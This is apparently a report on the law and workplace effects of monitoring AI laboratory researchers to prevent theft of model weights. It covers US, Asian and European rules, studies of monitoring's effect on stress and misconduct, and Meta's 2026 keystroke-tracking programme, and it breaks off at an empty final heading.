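The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors but covers many researchers and engineers. TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports that staff cited the Act in flyers against Meta's recording of their keystrokes.

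An employer can violate the Act by spying on this activity or giving staff the impression that it does. A trigger for source code sent to a personal account should cause no difficulty, but one for the words "union" or "petition" would be very hard to justify as a security measure. Neutral triggers can also catch protected activity by accident. If an engineer emails 300 colleagues about pay, a rule about bulk messages may raise an alert, and an analyst will read her email to find out why. The analyst should then close the alert and not tell the engineer's manager. From July 2027, SB 947 will also bar California employers from using software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them for it.

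Organizing doesn't give anyone a general right to copy confidential files. Separate whistleblower laws protect some people who disclose wrongdoing.

### Nationality, ancestry and the threat of espionage

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from treating people worse at work because of their race or national origin, which includes ancestry. A laboratory that recorded the screens of its Chinese-born engineers but not those of colleagues with the same access would risk a discrimination claim. Firing or demoting someone because of their national origin would be clearly illegal. It is less certain whether extra monitoring alone, with no other harm to the employee, is enough for a claim.

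Security officials can make a serious argument for considering origin, which is that foreign intelligence services use it to choose their targets. These services may find it easier to approach someone who speaks their language, travels to their country, or has parents there whom they can threaten.

Even if that is true, an employer can infer little from it about any one employee. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 staff are thieves, and 500 of the staff come from one country. If those 500 are five times as likely to steal as everyone else, they include about two of the thieves. Watching only them would subject about 498 innocent people to extra scrutiny and miss the other three thieves. It might also discourage people from reporting an approach by a foreign agent, because they would expect suspicion instead of help.

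Title VII has no general exception for espionage risk, and an accurate statistic about a group doesn't justify treating its members worse. But if the government requires a clearance for a position under a national-security program, an employer may refuse the job to someone who hasn't met the requirement. Export rules also require companies to get a licence before sharing certain technology with some foreign nationals. Those rules depend on citizenship and immigration status and don't apply to permanent residents, so they don't justify watching a naturalized American more closely.

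Otherwise, it is safest to base scrutiny on people's access and behavior. A laboratory can record every session with direct access to weights, require everyone to report suspicious approaches, and lend a clean laptop to anyone who travels to a high-risk country. The mismatch between Ding's badge and login records would have justified questions whatever his nationality. Neutral rules can still cause trouble if they mostly affect one group. An alert for every login from China would mainly flag people visiting family, so the laboratory should be able to show why it needs that alert for security and why a narrower one wouldn't be enough.

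Detectors can also pick up origin indirectly, through the languages people write in or the hours when they call relatives. An early version of AB 1883 would have banned surveillance tools from inferring ancestry, but legislators dropped that provision. SB 947 partly overlaps with it, because it forbids employers to use automated systems to infer characteristics that California's discrimination law protects. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), state regulations in force since October 2025 already impose anti-discrimination duties on employers that use such systems. A laboratory could check its detector by comparing how often it flags innocent people from different groups.

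### Canada and Asia

A research office abroad must usually follow the rules of the place where its staff work. In Canada, this can mean the province's rules. Since 2022, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to have a written policy on electronic monitoring, but the requirement doesn't limit what they monitor. Quebec's privacy law lets a company collect only the personal information it needs, even if the employee agrees to more. A laboratory with engineers in both Toronto and Montreal would find it simplest to follow Quebec's rule in both offices.

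Singapore and India are more accommodating to security teams. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act lets employers collect data without consent when this is reasonable for managing staff, though they generally have to tell staff the purpose. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets employers use personal data without consent for purposes that include preventing "corporate espionage" and protecting trade secrets. Most of the Act's duties begin in May 2027, under the timetable the Indian government set in November 2025.

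China's Personal Information Protection Law also lets employers process data without consent when they need it to manage staff under lawfully adopted workplace rules. Employers are expected under Chinese labour law to discuss such rules with staff or their representatives before adopting them. China also regulates exports of personal data, such as sending the resulting logs to a security team in California.

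In South Korea, companies with 30 or more employees must consult a joint council of managers and staff about installing equipment to monitor workers, and a separate law restricts intercepting messages. Japan relies on its general privacy law, which requires companies to specify why they use personal data. In its guidance, the regulator advises employers to write the purpose of monitoring into their internal rules and explain it to staff beforehand.

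## What may employers record in Europe?

European employers can usually log who opened, moved or sent company files. Recording everyone's keystrokes and screens all day is much harder to justify. Telling staff first isn't enough to make it lawful, although it settles most questions under US federal law. Under both human-rights and data-protection law in Europe, lawfulness also depends on whether the employer needs that much information. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some software that scores staff, and each country also has its own employment rules.

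### Two rulings from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 countries, including every EU member, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It judges whether a country protected someone's rights, so it doesn't rule against employers directly. But it expects national courts to apply its tests to employers. It has also noted that countries may change their systems to avoid similar findings (European Court of Human Rights, 2020).

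The main legal tests come from the case of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Romania. He had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer clients. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. It then showed him a 45-page transcript, which included intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using company resources for personal purposes. The European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017) recounts that Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, as did a first panel of the European Court. The court's Grand Chamber then ruled for Bărbulescu by 11 votes to six.

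He knew that the company banned private use, and it had circulated a notice about a colleague it had dismissed for this. But it had not told him how far the monitoring went or that it might read his messages. The judges said that an employer's instructions "could not reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

The second case, *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), began in a supermarket near Barcelona that had lost more than €80,000 in five months. In June 2009 the manager installed visible cameras, which he told staff about, and hidden ones aimed at the tills. After ten days he had footage of thefts, and the company dismissed 14 people. Five of them complained to the European Court of Human Rights, where a first panel agreed that Spain had failed to protect their privacy. The Grand Chamber later reversed that finding.

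The European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* lists the six factors that national courts should weigh, and the Spanish judgment adapts them to cameras.

| Factor | Bărbulescu | López Ribalda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear notice in advance | None about reading messages | None about the hidden cameras |
| Extent of the monitoring | All his messages, in real time | The tills only, for ten days |
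| Legitimate reasons | Theoretical risks, such as damage to computers | Large losses and a suspicion of theft |
| Less intrusive methods | Romanian courts barely considered them | Warning staff might have defeated the purpose |
| Consequences for staff | Dismissal | Dismissal, but the company used the footage only to deal with the thefts |
| Safeguards | Courts never established when the employer first read the messages | A union representative saw the footage, and staff could complain to a regulator |

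The Spanish ruling allows secret monitoring only in narrow circumstances. The judges relied on a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and on the size of the losses, and said "the slightest suspicion" was not enough. They also stressed that the tills were open to the public, and said people's expectation of privacy remains high in closed offices. A researcher's laptop is probably more like an office than a till, since it may hold private messages as well as company files.

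### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to computer records about identifiable people, such as a laboratory's logs of file transfers by researchers in its EU offices. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and Switzerland has a similar law.

An employer first needs a legal basis for monitoring, usually "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the employer must have a genuine purpose, need the data for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the effect on staff. The GDPR names network security as a legitimate interest, so a laboratory should easily meet the first requirement. Consent is a weaker basis because an engineer who depends on her salary can't freely refuse, and she can withdraw consent at any time. The signed policy that gives an American employer consent therefore serves in Europe mainly as proof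 that she knew about the monitoring.

The laboratory may collect no more than it needs. To catch an upload to a personal account, it needs the file's name and size, the destination, the time and the account that sent it. It probably doesn't need screenshots. The European Court of Human Rights similarly distinguishes monitoring the flow of communications from monitoring their content, which requires "weightier justification".

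Before recording starts, the company must tell staff what data it collects and why, its legal basis, who receives the data, how long it keeps the data and whether the data leave Europe. Saying "we may monitor our systems" would be too vague. The company can meet this duty without publishing its trigger thresholds.

Systematic monitoring of staff normally also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of why the company needs the monitoring, what harm it could do and how the company will reduce that harm. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before the monitoring begins.

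The GDPR sets no general fixed limit on how long a company may keep logs, but the company must be able to justify the period it chooses. Google needed 19 months of logs to trace all of Linwei Ding's uploads. A European laboratory would struggle to justify keeping all its logs for that long, but it could more easily justify keeping a narrow set, such as records of uploads to outside addresses by people with access to the most valuable material.

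An engineer can ask her employer for a copy of her data, including logs tied to her name, and the employer must usually provide it within a month. The company may have to remove other people's details, and national exemptions can let it withhold some records while it investigates her. If software alone makes a significant decision about her, she can also ask how it reached the result. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. A regulator or court must weigh the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

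Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid those rules. In 2023 the same court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that dismissed whoever came top of a suspicion ranking would struggle to argue that a manager had made the decision. California's SB 947 addresses the same problem by requiring someone to corroborate the result.

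Transferring the logs to a US parent company must meet separate conditions, and letting analysts there view them remotely counts as a transfer. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework permits such transfers if the parent has signed up and its certification covers staff records. Otherwise, the companies generally need standard contract terms and an assessment of US surveillance law. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

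Even an employer that can lawfully transfer employee data out of Europe may not send all of it. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded an employee €200 because his employer had sent more of his data to its US parent company than an agreement with staff representatives allowed. It would be safer to keep raw logs in Europe and send only alerts, with a code in place of the engineer's name until someone has checked the alert.

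### When a security tool counts as high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others it classes as high-risk. The high-risk category includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promoting or dismissing them. The Act doesn't mention insider-threat software, so the software's status under the Act depends on how it works and what the company uses it for.

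| Tool | Likely status under the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| A rule, written by an analyst, that flags more than 50 files copied after 8 p.m. | Outside the Act, because simple rules that people write are not AI |
| An AI scanner that looks for malware and does not assess staff | AI, but outside the employment category |
| An AI filter that blocks uploads resembling secret documents | Probably outside the employment category, unless the company also uses it to assess people |
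| A detector that learns each person's habits and ranks staff by suspicion | Probably high-risk |
| Software that infers anger from someone's face, voice or typing rhythm | Banned at work |
| Software that infers anger from the words in a chat | Outside the ban, but probably high-risk if the company uses it to assess staff |

If a ranking tool produces a list of named employees to investigate, its vendor has a weak argument that it protects computers and doesn't evaluate workers. The Act exempts some tools in the high-risk categories that do only minor preparatory work, but not any that profile people. It would be hard to argue that a system like Google's Facade, which compares what an employee opens with what her colleagues open, doesn't profile people.

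The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions has applied since February 2025. It has an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the European Commission's guidelines limit this to protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. Under the guidelines, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes typing rhythm but not the meaning of typed words. California's ban is broader and probably covers the text of chats too.

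The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk employment tools from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. From then on, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected staff before it starts using such a tool. It must also assign competent people to oversee the tool and generally keep the tool's own logs for at least six months. Vendors must state how accurate their products are. Tools already in use by that date are generally exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly.

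The delay affects only the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a laboratory that buys a ranking tool in 2026 still needs a legal basis, must notify staff and probably needs an impact assessment. The AI Act also applies when a company outside the EU runs the tool and uses its results inside the EU, so it would still cover a company that scores Munich staff from California.

### Germany

Employees in Germany have more say over monitoring than most. If their office has a works council, which employees elect, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to almost any logging software, whatever its purpose. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. An employer doesn't need this agreement where there is no works council, but staff can elect one in most workplaces with at least five permanent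 employees.

The best-known German ruling on user activity monitoring concerned a web developer whose employer dismissed him for using his work computer privately. According to *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017), the employer had told staff in April 2015 that it would log all internet traffic and the use of its systems. Its software recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. On July 27, 2017, the Federal Labour Court held that using such software is unlawful unless concrete facts point to a crime or another serious breach by the monitored employee. The court also refused to accept the recordings as evidence.

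German regulators' accounts differ on how much the staff knew. According to *Keine Kündigung infolge illegaler Überwachung des PC!* (2017), by Thuringia's data-protection authority (TLfDI), the employer had told them about software that recorded keystrokes. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Bundesarbeitsgericht* (2017) mentions only a general warning about logging. In both accounts, warning the staff did not remove the company's need for suspicion.

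The suspicion doesn't have to amount to proof, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 395/15* (2016) requires it to go beyond vague hints and conjecture when an employer collects data to uncover a crime. The court's *2 AZR 597/16* (2017), which concerned a private detective, also allows covert surveillance on suspicion of a serious breach of duty, even one that isn't criminal. Ding's unexplained upload of 66 files to a personal account would probably have been enough, though a high score from a detector whose alerts are right 7% of the time might not be.

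These cases applied a provision of German law that moved to a new section in May 2018. Mondaq's *Digital Surveillance In The Workplace* explains that the provision requires monitoring to be necessary, which in practice means proportionate. A 2023 EU ruling cast doubt on part of the new section, but the GDPR imposes a similar test.

Works councils cannot waive those limits. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that their agreements with employers must satisfy the GDPR in full. However, German courts don't exclude all improperly collected evidence. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled that footage from visible cameras can be used as evidence of deliberate misconduct even if the employer broke data-protection rules. A company with openly announced event logs is therefore in a better position to use its records as evidence than one with a keylogger.

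### France

French employers must tell staff about monitoring and, in companies with at least 50 people, consult an elected committee first. Unlike a German works council, the committee can't veto the monitoring. France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, has fined several employers for watching staff too closely.

In December 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined a property company €40,000. The company's software took regular screenshots of the computers of people working from home and detected any period of three to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) reports that the company used the software on some employees' machines for about a year. The CNIL also objected that the company had no impact assessment and that several people shared an administrator account. It took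 the company's small size into account when setting the fine, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025).

That company was measuring productivity. A laboratory that took screenshots to protect model weights would have a more serious purpose, but it would still have to explain why it needed pictures of everything its researchers did. According to Botchorichvili's *France*, the CNIL's position is that remote work cannot justify permanent surveillance.

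The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes its larger case, a €32 million fine against Amazon's French warehouse business, which used handheld scanners to measure how fast people worked and when they stopped. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that France's highest administrative court reduced the fine to €15 million in December 2025. The court accepted three of the measurements the CNIL had called illegal, including one that recorded breaks in scanning of more than ten minutes.

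The court approved measurements that started only under narrow conditions, which is somewhat encouraging for employers that use specific triggers. But it agreed that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep all its indicators on each worker for 31 days. Amazon used them for purposes such as planning and coaching, for which the CNIL thought weekly totals would be enough. The ruling does not set a general limit for security logs, which the CNIL's 2021 recommendation on logging suggests keeping for six months to a year, and sometimes longer.

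In 2013 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, said that a strong security need, such as preventing the disclosure of industrial secrets, could justify recording keystrokes if staff received specific notice. A laboratory could use this as an unusually direct argument for keystroke recording, but the guidance is older than the GDPR and doesn't approve recording a whole workforce.

### Italy, the United Kingdom and Switzerland

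Italy's Workers' Statute lets employers use equipment that could monitor staff remotely, but only for organizational needs, safety or the protection of company property. The employer usually needs an agreement with union representatives or permission from the labour inspectorate. Tools that people use to do their work are exempt, but a hidden recorder on a laptop wouldn't count as one.

In 2024 guidance, the Italian regulator said that employers should normally keep records of who emailed whom, excluding message contents, for no more than 21 days unless they follow the union procedure. In 2025 it fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000 after finding that the government had kept such records for 90 days and staff browsing logs for a year.

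Italy's Supreme Court lets employers investigate a well-founded suspicion outside that procedure, but only with data they gather after the suspicion arises. This would be a serious obstacle for a laboratory that reviewed the previous 60 days of activity whenever someone resigned. Before the resignation, the laboratory would need to have set up the logs under a union agreement and told staff that they could be used this way.

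UK rules are more flexible. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires monitoring to be necessary, proportionate and transparent. Its guidance covers screen captures as well as video and audio recording, according to Lewis Silkin. British employers don't need a works council's agreement. Rules from 2018 also allow them to intercept messages on their own systems for purposes such as detecting crime or unauthorized use, if they make all reasonable efforts to tell users. Covert monitoring is for exceptional cases. Mondaq's *Installing hidden CCTV leading to workplace dismissals did not violate employees' rights* describes older ICO guidance that gave suspected crime or serious misconduct as examples, and the current guidance is broadly similar.

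A change in UK law in February 2026 may help laboratories. Companies that need personal data to prevent or investigate a crime, or to safeguard national security, no longer have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, but they must still show that the data are necessary. Taking trade secrets for a foreign power is a specific offence in the UK, so monitoring to detect it fits the new rule fairly well. However, staff who move to a rival with a few documents may have broken only civil law.

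A Swiss ordinance on workers' health bans systems meant to monitor behaviour at work. A company may run systems for other reasons, such as security, if it designs them to avoid harming staff. In 2013 the Federal Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a public employer in Ticino suspected an employee of using his work computer for private purposes and secretly installed spyware on it. The spyware recorded his activity, including screenshots, for about three months. The court found this unlawful and disproportionate, because the employer could have blocked websites or checked its logs instead.

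### Do AI secrets justify wider monitoring?

A laboratory can object that these precedents, which concern private chats, supermarket thefts and the use of a work computer, involve very small stakes. Losing a frontier model's weights would harm it far more, and it couldn't make them secret again. The judges in the Spanish case counted the size of the losses as a reason for monitoring, so the same tests might allow more monitoring at an AI laboratory, though no European court appears to have decided a case about one.

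A laboratory can also argue that requiring suspicion before recording is partly circular, because suspicion often comes from records. EU trade-secret law, like US law, protects secrets only if their owners take reasonable steps to keep them secret.

These arguments justify event logs better than they justify recording keystrokes and screens. Google traced Ding's uploads with ordinary activity records, so a laboratory's need for such records doesn't by itself justify capturing content. A judge who applied the Strasbourg tests would also ask why the laboratory hadn't first tried two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. The laboratory's best answer would be that those measures protect short research documents poorly.

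National security is a weak justification for monitoring by a private company. The GDPR lets governments pass laws that restrict privacy rights for national security, but a company can't exempt itself. A US directive or a Pentagon contract doesn't create a "legal obligation" under the GDPR either, because the obligation has to come from EU or member-state law. A laboratory's legal position would change considerably if Germany or France required it to monitor people with access to model weights. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which would not normally include a system that a company uses to protect its own products.

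### All five US capabilities in four cities

The table covers a hypothetical laboratory that wants to monitor its researchers in Munich, Paris, London and Zurich with the five capabilities that US agencies must have on classified networks. The laboratory would run all five all day on every researcher's company laptop, after giving proper notice and completing an impact assessment. "Suspicion only" means that the laboratory could probably switch a capability on for one person, for a limited time, when concrete facts point to serious misconduct.

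| Capability | Munich | Paris | London | Zurich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keystrokes | Suspicion only | Suspicion only, with an arguable exception for a small group | Suspicion only | Likely unlawful |
| Full application content | Suspicion only | Suspicion only | Suspicion only | Suspicion only |
| Screen capture | Suspicion only | Suspicion only | Suspicion only | Likely unlawful |
| File shadowing | Likely lawful, with any works council's agreement | Likely lawful | Likely lawful | Likely lawful |
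| Attribution to a person | Likely lawful, with any works council's agreement | Likely lawful | Likely lawful | Likely lawful |

These are estimates, and the London column is the least certain because British law relies more on case-by-case judgement.

Keystroke recording is the hardest to defend because it collects passwords, private messages and abandoned drafts along with any evidence of theft. For an employer in Munich, a German court ruling addresses it directly. In Paris, the CNIL's old guidance might support recording a few people who handle the most valuable secrets. The law is strictest in Zurich, since the Ticino employer lost even though it suspected its employee of private browsing. Suspected espionage would be much more serious, but a Swiss company in that position would be wiser to call the police than to install a keylogger. Meta limited its keystroke recording to staff in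 the US.

Full content capture would store every email and chat, including messages to a doctor, a union or a regulator, some of which the EU's whistleblower directive protects. The laboratory doesn't need to store all of these messages to prevent theft. Data loss prevention software can scan outgoing files for codenames and keep only the matches. This is probably lawful in all four cities if staff know about it and any works council in Munich agrees. French law presumes that material on a work device is professional unless the employee clearly marked it as personal, so a Paris employer can open a particular work email more easily than it can copy everything.

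Screen capture raises similar problems, and people can't easily keep private material out of it. The employer fined in France had taken regular screenshots of people at home. A laboratory would have a better case if a specific event, such as an attempt to send a protected file to a personal account, triggered a recording of a few minutes. The German works council would still have to agree, and a Zurich court might object.

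File shadowing tracks the company's documents, so it collects little about anyone's private life. The laboratory should limit it to protected folders, because software that tracked every file on a laptop would also track personal files, such as an engineer's tax return. Recording the history of one document is less intrusive than ranking everyone who has opened it, and such a ranking might also fall under the AI Act.

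Attribution is the easiest of the five to justify, and European regulators sometimes penalize companies for lacking it. The CNIL criticized Amazon because several people shared one account for its video software, which made it harder to trace who had looked at the images.

The laboratory could therefore probably run two of the five capabilities routinely in all four cities. It may also be able to record privileged sessions on the training cluster. These recordings would cover only people using powerful access, for short periods on company machines, where they have little reason to type anything private. A text recording made at the gateway would be easier to defend than video of the whole screen. Neither the German nor the Swiss ruling involved monitoring this limited, so the laboratory could reasonably argue that neither ruling applies.

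## What does monitoring do to trust, work and retention?

Employees who are monitored electronically are, on average, slightly more stressed and less satisfied than other staff, and they don't perform any better. They also seem to break slightly more rules. Most of this research took place in call centres or psychology experiments, so it is weak evidence about security monitoring of AI researchers. There appear to be no public data on whether monitoring has made people leave an AI laboratory or turn down a job there. The best-documented protest against monitoring at an AI company happened at Meta in 2026, but Meta was recording its staff to train AI models, not to detect theft.

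### Two reviews of the research

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) averaged the results of 94 samples covering 23,461 people and found more stress among monitored workers and no gain in performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reached similar conclusions from 70 samples and 233 results. The two reviews presumably share many of their studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

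Siegel and colleagues report each average as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if there is no relationship. The last column of the table converts *r* into a comparison between a randomly chosen monitored staff member and a randomly chosen unmonitored one. If monitoring made no difference, each would score higher in about 50 of 100 such pairs. The conversion assumes that the two groups are the same size and that scores follow a bell curve.

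| Outcome | Samples | *r* (95% confidence interval) | In 100 random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | The monitored person is more satisfied in 44 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | The monitored person is more stressed in 56 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | The monitored person performs better in 49 |
| Misconduct | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | The monitored person misbehaves more in 55 |

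These differences are small. Siegel and colleagues argue that the effects probably do severe harm to people who are monitored for years. That could be true, but the averages don't measure how the effects build up over a career.

How employers use the data may matter more than whether they collect it. When the monitoring system gave workers feedback on their performance, the correlation with satisfaction fell to −0.31 and the correlation with stress rose to 0.27. A correlation of 0.27 means that if 100 monitored workers were each paired with an unmonitored one, the monitored worker would be more stressed in about 65 pairs. The satisfaction figure rests on only two samples and the stress figure on four, so both are tentative. Still, they are a reason for a laboratory to keep security records away from the managers who set targets and write performance reviews.

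### Why the averages say little about security

Many of the people in these studies were students or clerical workers. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. In another, they folded paper planes. Half the studies date from 2009 or earlier. AI researchers are used to deciding how they work, so they might resent monitoring more than call-centre agents do. Or they might mind it less, because a security team doesn't count the tasks they finish. The studies don't settle which is more likely.

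The stress result also depends on the setting. Psychology experiments found no average effect on stress (*r* = 0.00), while studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. A five-minute experiment with a box of pegs is probably too short to cause much stress. But call-centre staff may also be stressed by quotas and angry customers, which are common in monitored jobs.

The misconduct result is the most relevant to insider threats and probably the least reliable. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory experiment. Most of the others show only that monitoring and misconduct occur together, possibly because employers with more misconduct install more monitoring. The studies also measured misconduct, including private web browsing, by asking employees about themselves or their coworkers. Such questionnaires are unlikely to uncover a theft of trade secrets.

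The link between monitoring and misconduct also seems to vary a lot between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation averages 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across studies. Most workplaces would then fall between about −0.22 and 0.40, so monitoring probably goes with less misconduct in some of them.

Even a correct average could mislead a security team, because it would mostly reflect common, minor misconduct. Suppose monitoring at a company of 5,000 people deters two of five would-be thieves and leads 250 others to take longer breaks. A staff survey would show a rise in misconduct but not the two prevented thefts, though the company would almost certainly be better off.

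### Does being watched weaken responsibility?

If monitoring does increase rule-breaking, one explanation is that employees take the monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate by working less or stealing. Another is that people who know they are being watched leave it to the watcher to keep them honest. *Stripped of Agency*, a peer-reviewed paper by Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, tested the second explanation.

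*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), an article for managers, describes two studies. In the first, a survey of more than 100 US employees, monitored employees were more likely to report stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. This survey has the same weakness as the others, since the monitoring may have been a response to the misconduct.

The second study was an experiment, which avoids that problem. Thiel and colleagues gave 200 US employees a series of tasks and told half of them they would be under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had a chance to cheat, and those who had been told this cheated more. They were also more likely to say that whoever oversaw the surveillance was responsible for their own behavior.

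The result is surprising because most people would expect someone who feels watched to cheat less. But the participants had little to lose. An engineer who copies model weights risks her career and possibly prison, so fear of getting caught should matter much more to her. The result may apply better to small security rules. If she thinks security is the monitoring team's job, she may be quicker to lend a colleague her badge or leave a confidential document on a printer. Habits like these can also hide serious theft, as the badge swiping at Google hid Ding's.

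Chase Thiel told Brink News that his team had found a "strong correlation" between monitoring and deviance. The average correlation across 11 samples is much weaker, at 0.09. That average includes a 2021 study by Thiel's team, so it doesn't independently support their finding.

No direct replication of the cheating experiment appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, and it still needs to be repeated with professionals who are protecting something valuable. Newer research has looked at related questions. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg) examined whether giving staff a say in the monitoring changes its effect on their well-being. *Watched but Not Seen* (Jansen, Noorda and colleagues, 2026) studied whether monitored workers feel that others recognize them.

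### What makes monitoring easier to accept

Employees' attitudes depend partly on how their employer monitors them. An early version of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Thiel and colleagues found that people who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility, though the researchers expect monitoring always to weaken it at least somewhat.

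Explaining the purpose of monitoring may not be enough. Ethical Systems' research summary *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study in which Holt, Lang and Sutton asked people to judge a company from a description. When the description included heavy monitoring, adding the usual justifications didn't make the company seem more ethical. Siegel and colleagues also looked for differences by employers' stated purpose, but had too few studies to draw a conclusion.

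So the evidence favours collecting less data over explaining the monitoring more fully, although a laboratory can do both. It could tell staff that it logs every transfer to an outside address and records every session with direct access to weights, but does not monitor their chats or screens.

Fairness also depends on what happens after an alert. Most alerts are false, so most people the security team contacts will be innocent. An analyst does much less damage by asking someone privately about a transfer, accepting a good explanation and closing the matter than by suspending their account and telling their manager. Staff will also notice if most of the people questioned are from one country.

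None of this research shows that fair monitoring catches more thieves. It mainly measures attitudes and minor misconduct. Acceptance of monitoring still has some security value, because people who trust the security team are presumably more willing to report a lost laptop or a suspicious stranger.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to its staff in April 2026. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' work computers and took some screenshots, according to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, it covered contingent workers as well as permanent staff and ran in a list of approved apps and sites, including Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code. Meta left out staff in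 Europe, where the law is stricter.

Meta wanted its AI models to learn how people use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, so that the models could eventually do office work on their own. It promised to use the data only for this purpose. In the most popular comment under the announcement, someone asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that nobody could opt out on a work laptop.

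On May 12, Meta employees left flyers in several US offices calling the company an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asking colleagues to sign a petition, according to The Indian Express' *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*. Meta was about to lay off 10% of its workforce, and many employees thought the recordings would train their replacements. Some British employees started a union drive, although MCI didn't record them.

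Meta loosened its employee-tracking program on June 2. *Meta scales back internal mouse-tracking tech plan, citing staff concerns* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Meta offered full exemptions to staff who regularly handled sensitive information, remote workers with limited bandwidth, and people who couldn't easily keep a laptop plugged in. The bandwidth exemption followed complaints that the software was using up people's home internet.

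Then an employee reported that everyone at Meta could open data from the program. An internal document listed private conversations and performance data among the exposed material. Paul and Singh report in *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* that Meta announced on June 22 it would pause MCI while it investigated. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Reuters had reported in May that MCI was collecting more data than Meta had first described and storing it unencrypted.

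The program was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said participation would be optional if the program resumed, but hadn't said whether it had used the recordings to train a model, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

The petition apparently kept gaining signatures. News reports put the count at over 1,500 in early June, over 1,600 later that month, when Eastern Eye's *Meta pauses AI tracking programme after employee backlash over workplace surveillance* covered the pause, and over 1,800 in Business Standard's September article. TNW put Meta's workforce at 78,865 before the layoffs, so between 2% and 3% of staff signed. The share who opposed MCI was probably higher, because signing a petition against your employer just before mass layoffs takes some courage, and the workforce figure includes people outside the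 US, whom MCI never recorded.

### What the Meta case shows about security monitoring

The protest is a poor guide to how researchers would react to security monitoring. Meta's staff objected partly because they feared for their jobs, which a system for detecting theft wouldn't threaten in the same way. A source told Business Insider that Meta had already monitored activity on its machines in some form for years. That earlier monitoring doesn't seem to have provoked a comparable protest. Staff may have accepted its purpose. They may also have known little about it, since they didn't have to click on a pop-up and it didn't drain their batteries.

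Meta's concessions wouldn't suit a security program either. A thief would pause the monitoring before copying anything. Exempting people who handle sensitive information makes sense if the aim is to keep secrets out of a training set, but a security program should monitor those people most closely.

The data exposure is more relevant, because a security team that recorded keystrokes and screens would hold the same kind of material, which is itself worth stealing. Meta has many capable engineers and said its program had gone through several layers of risk review, yet it left the data open to the whole company within about two months of launch. A leak would expose much less if a laboratory stored only event logs.

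The case also shows how hard it is for staff to check a promise about how their data will be used. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees that the company wasn't using any of the data for surveillance or to track performance. He may have been right, but employees had only his word for it. Staff would have the same reason to doubt a security team that promised never to pass its recordings to managers.

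### Would researchers leave?

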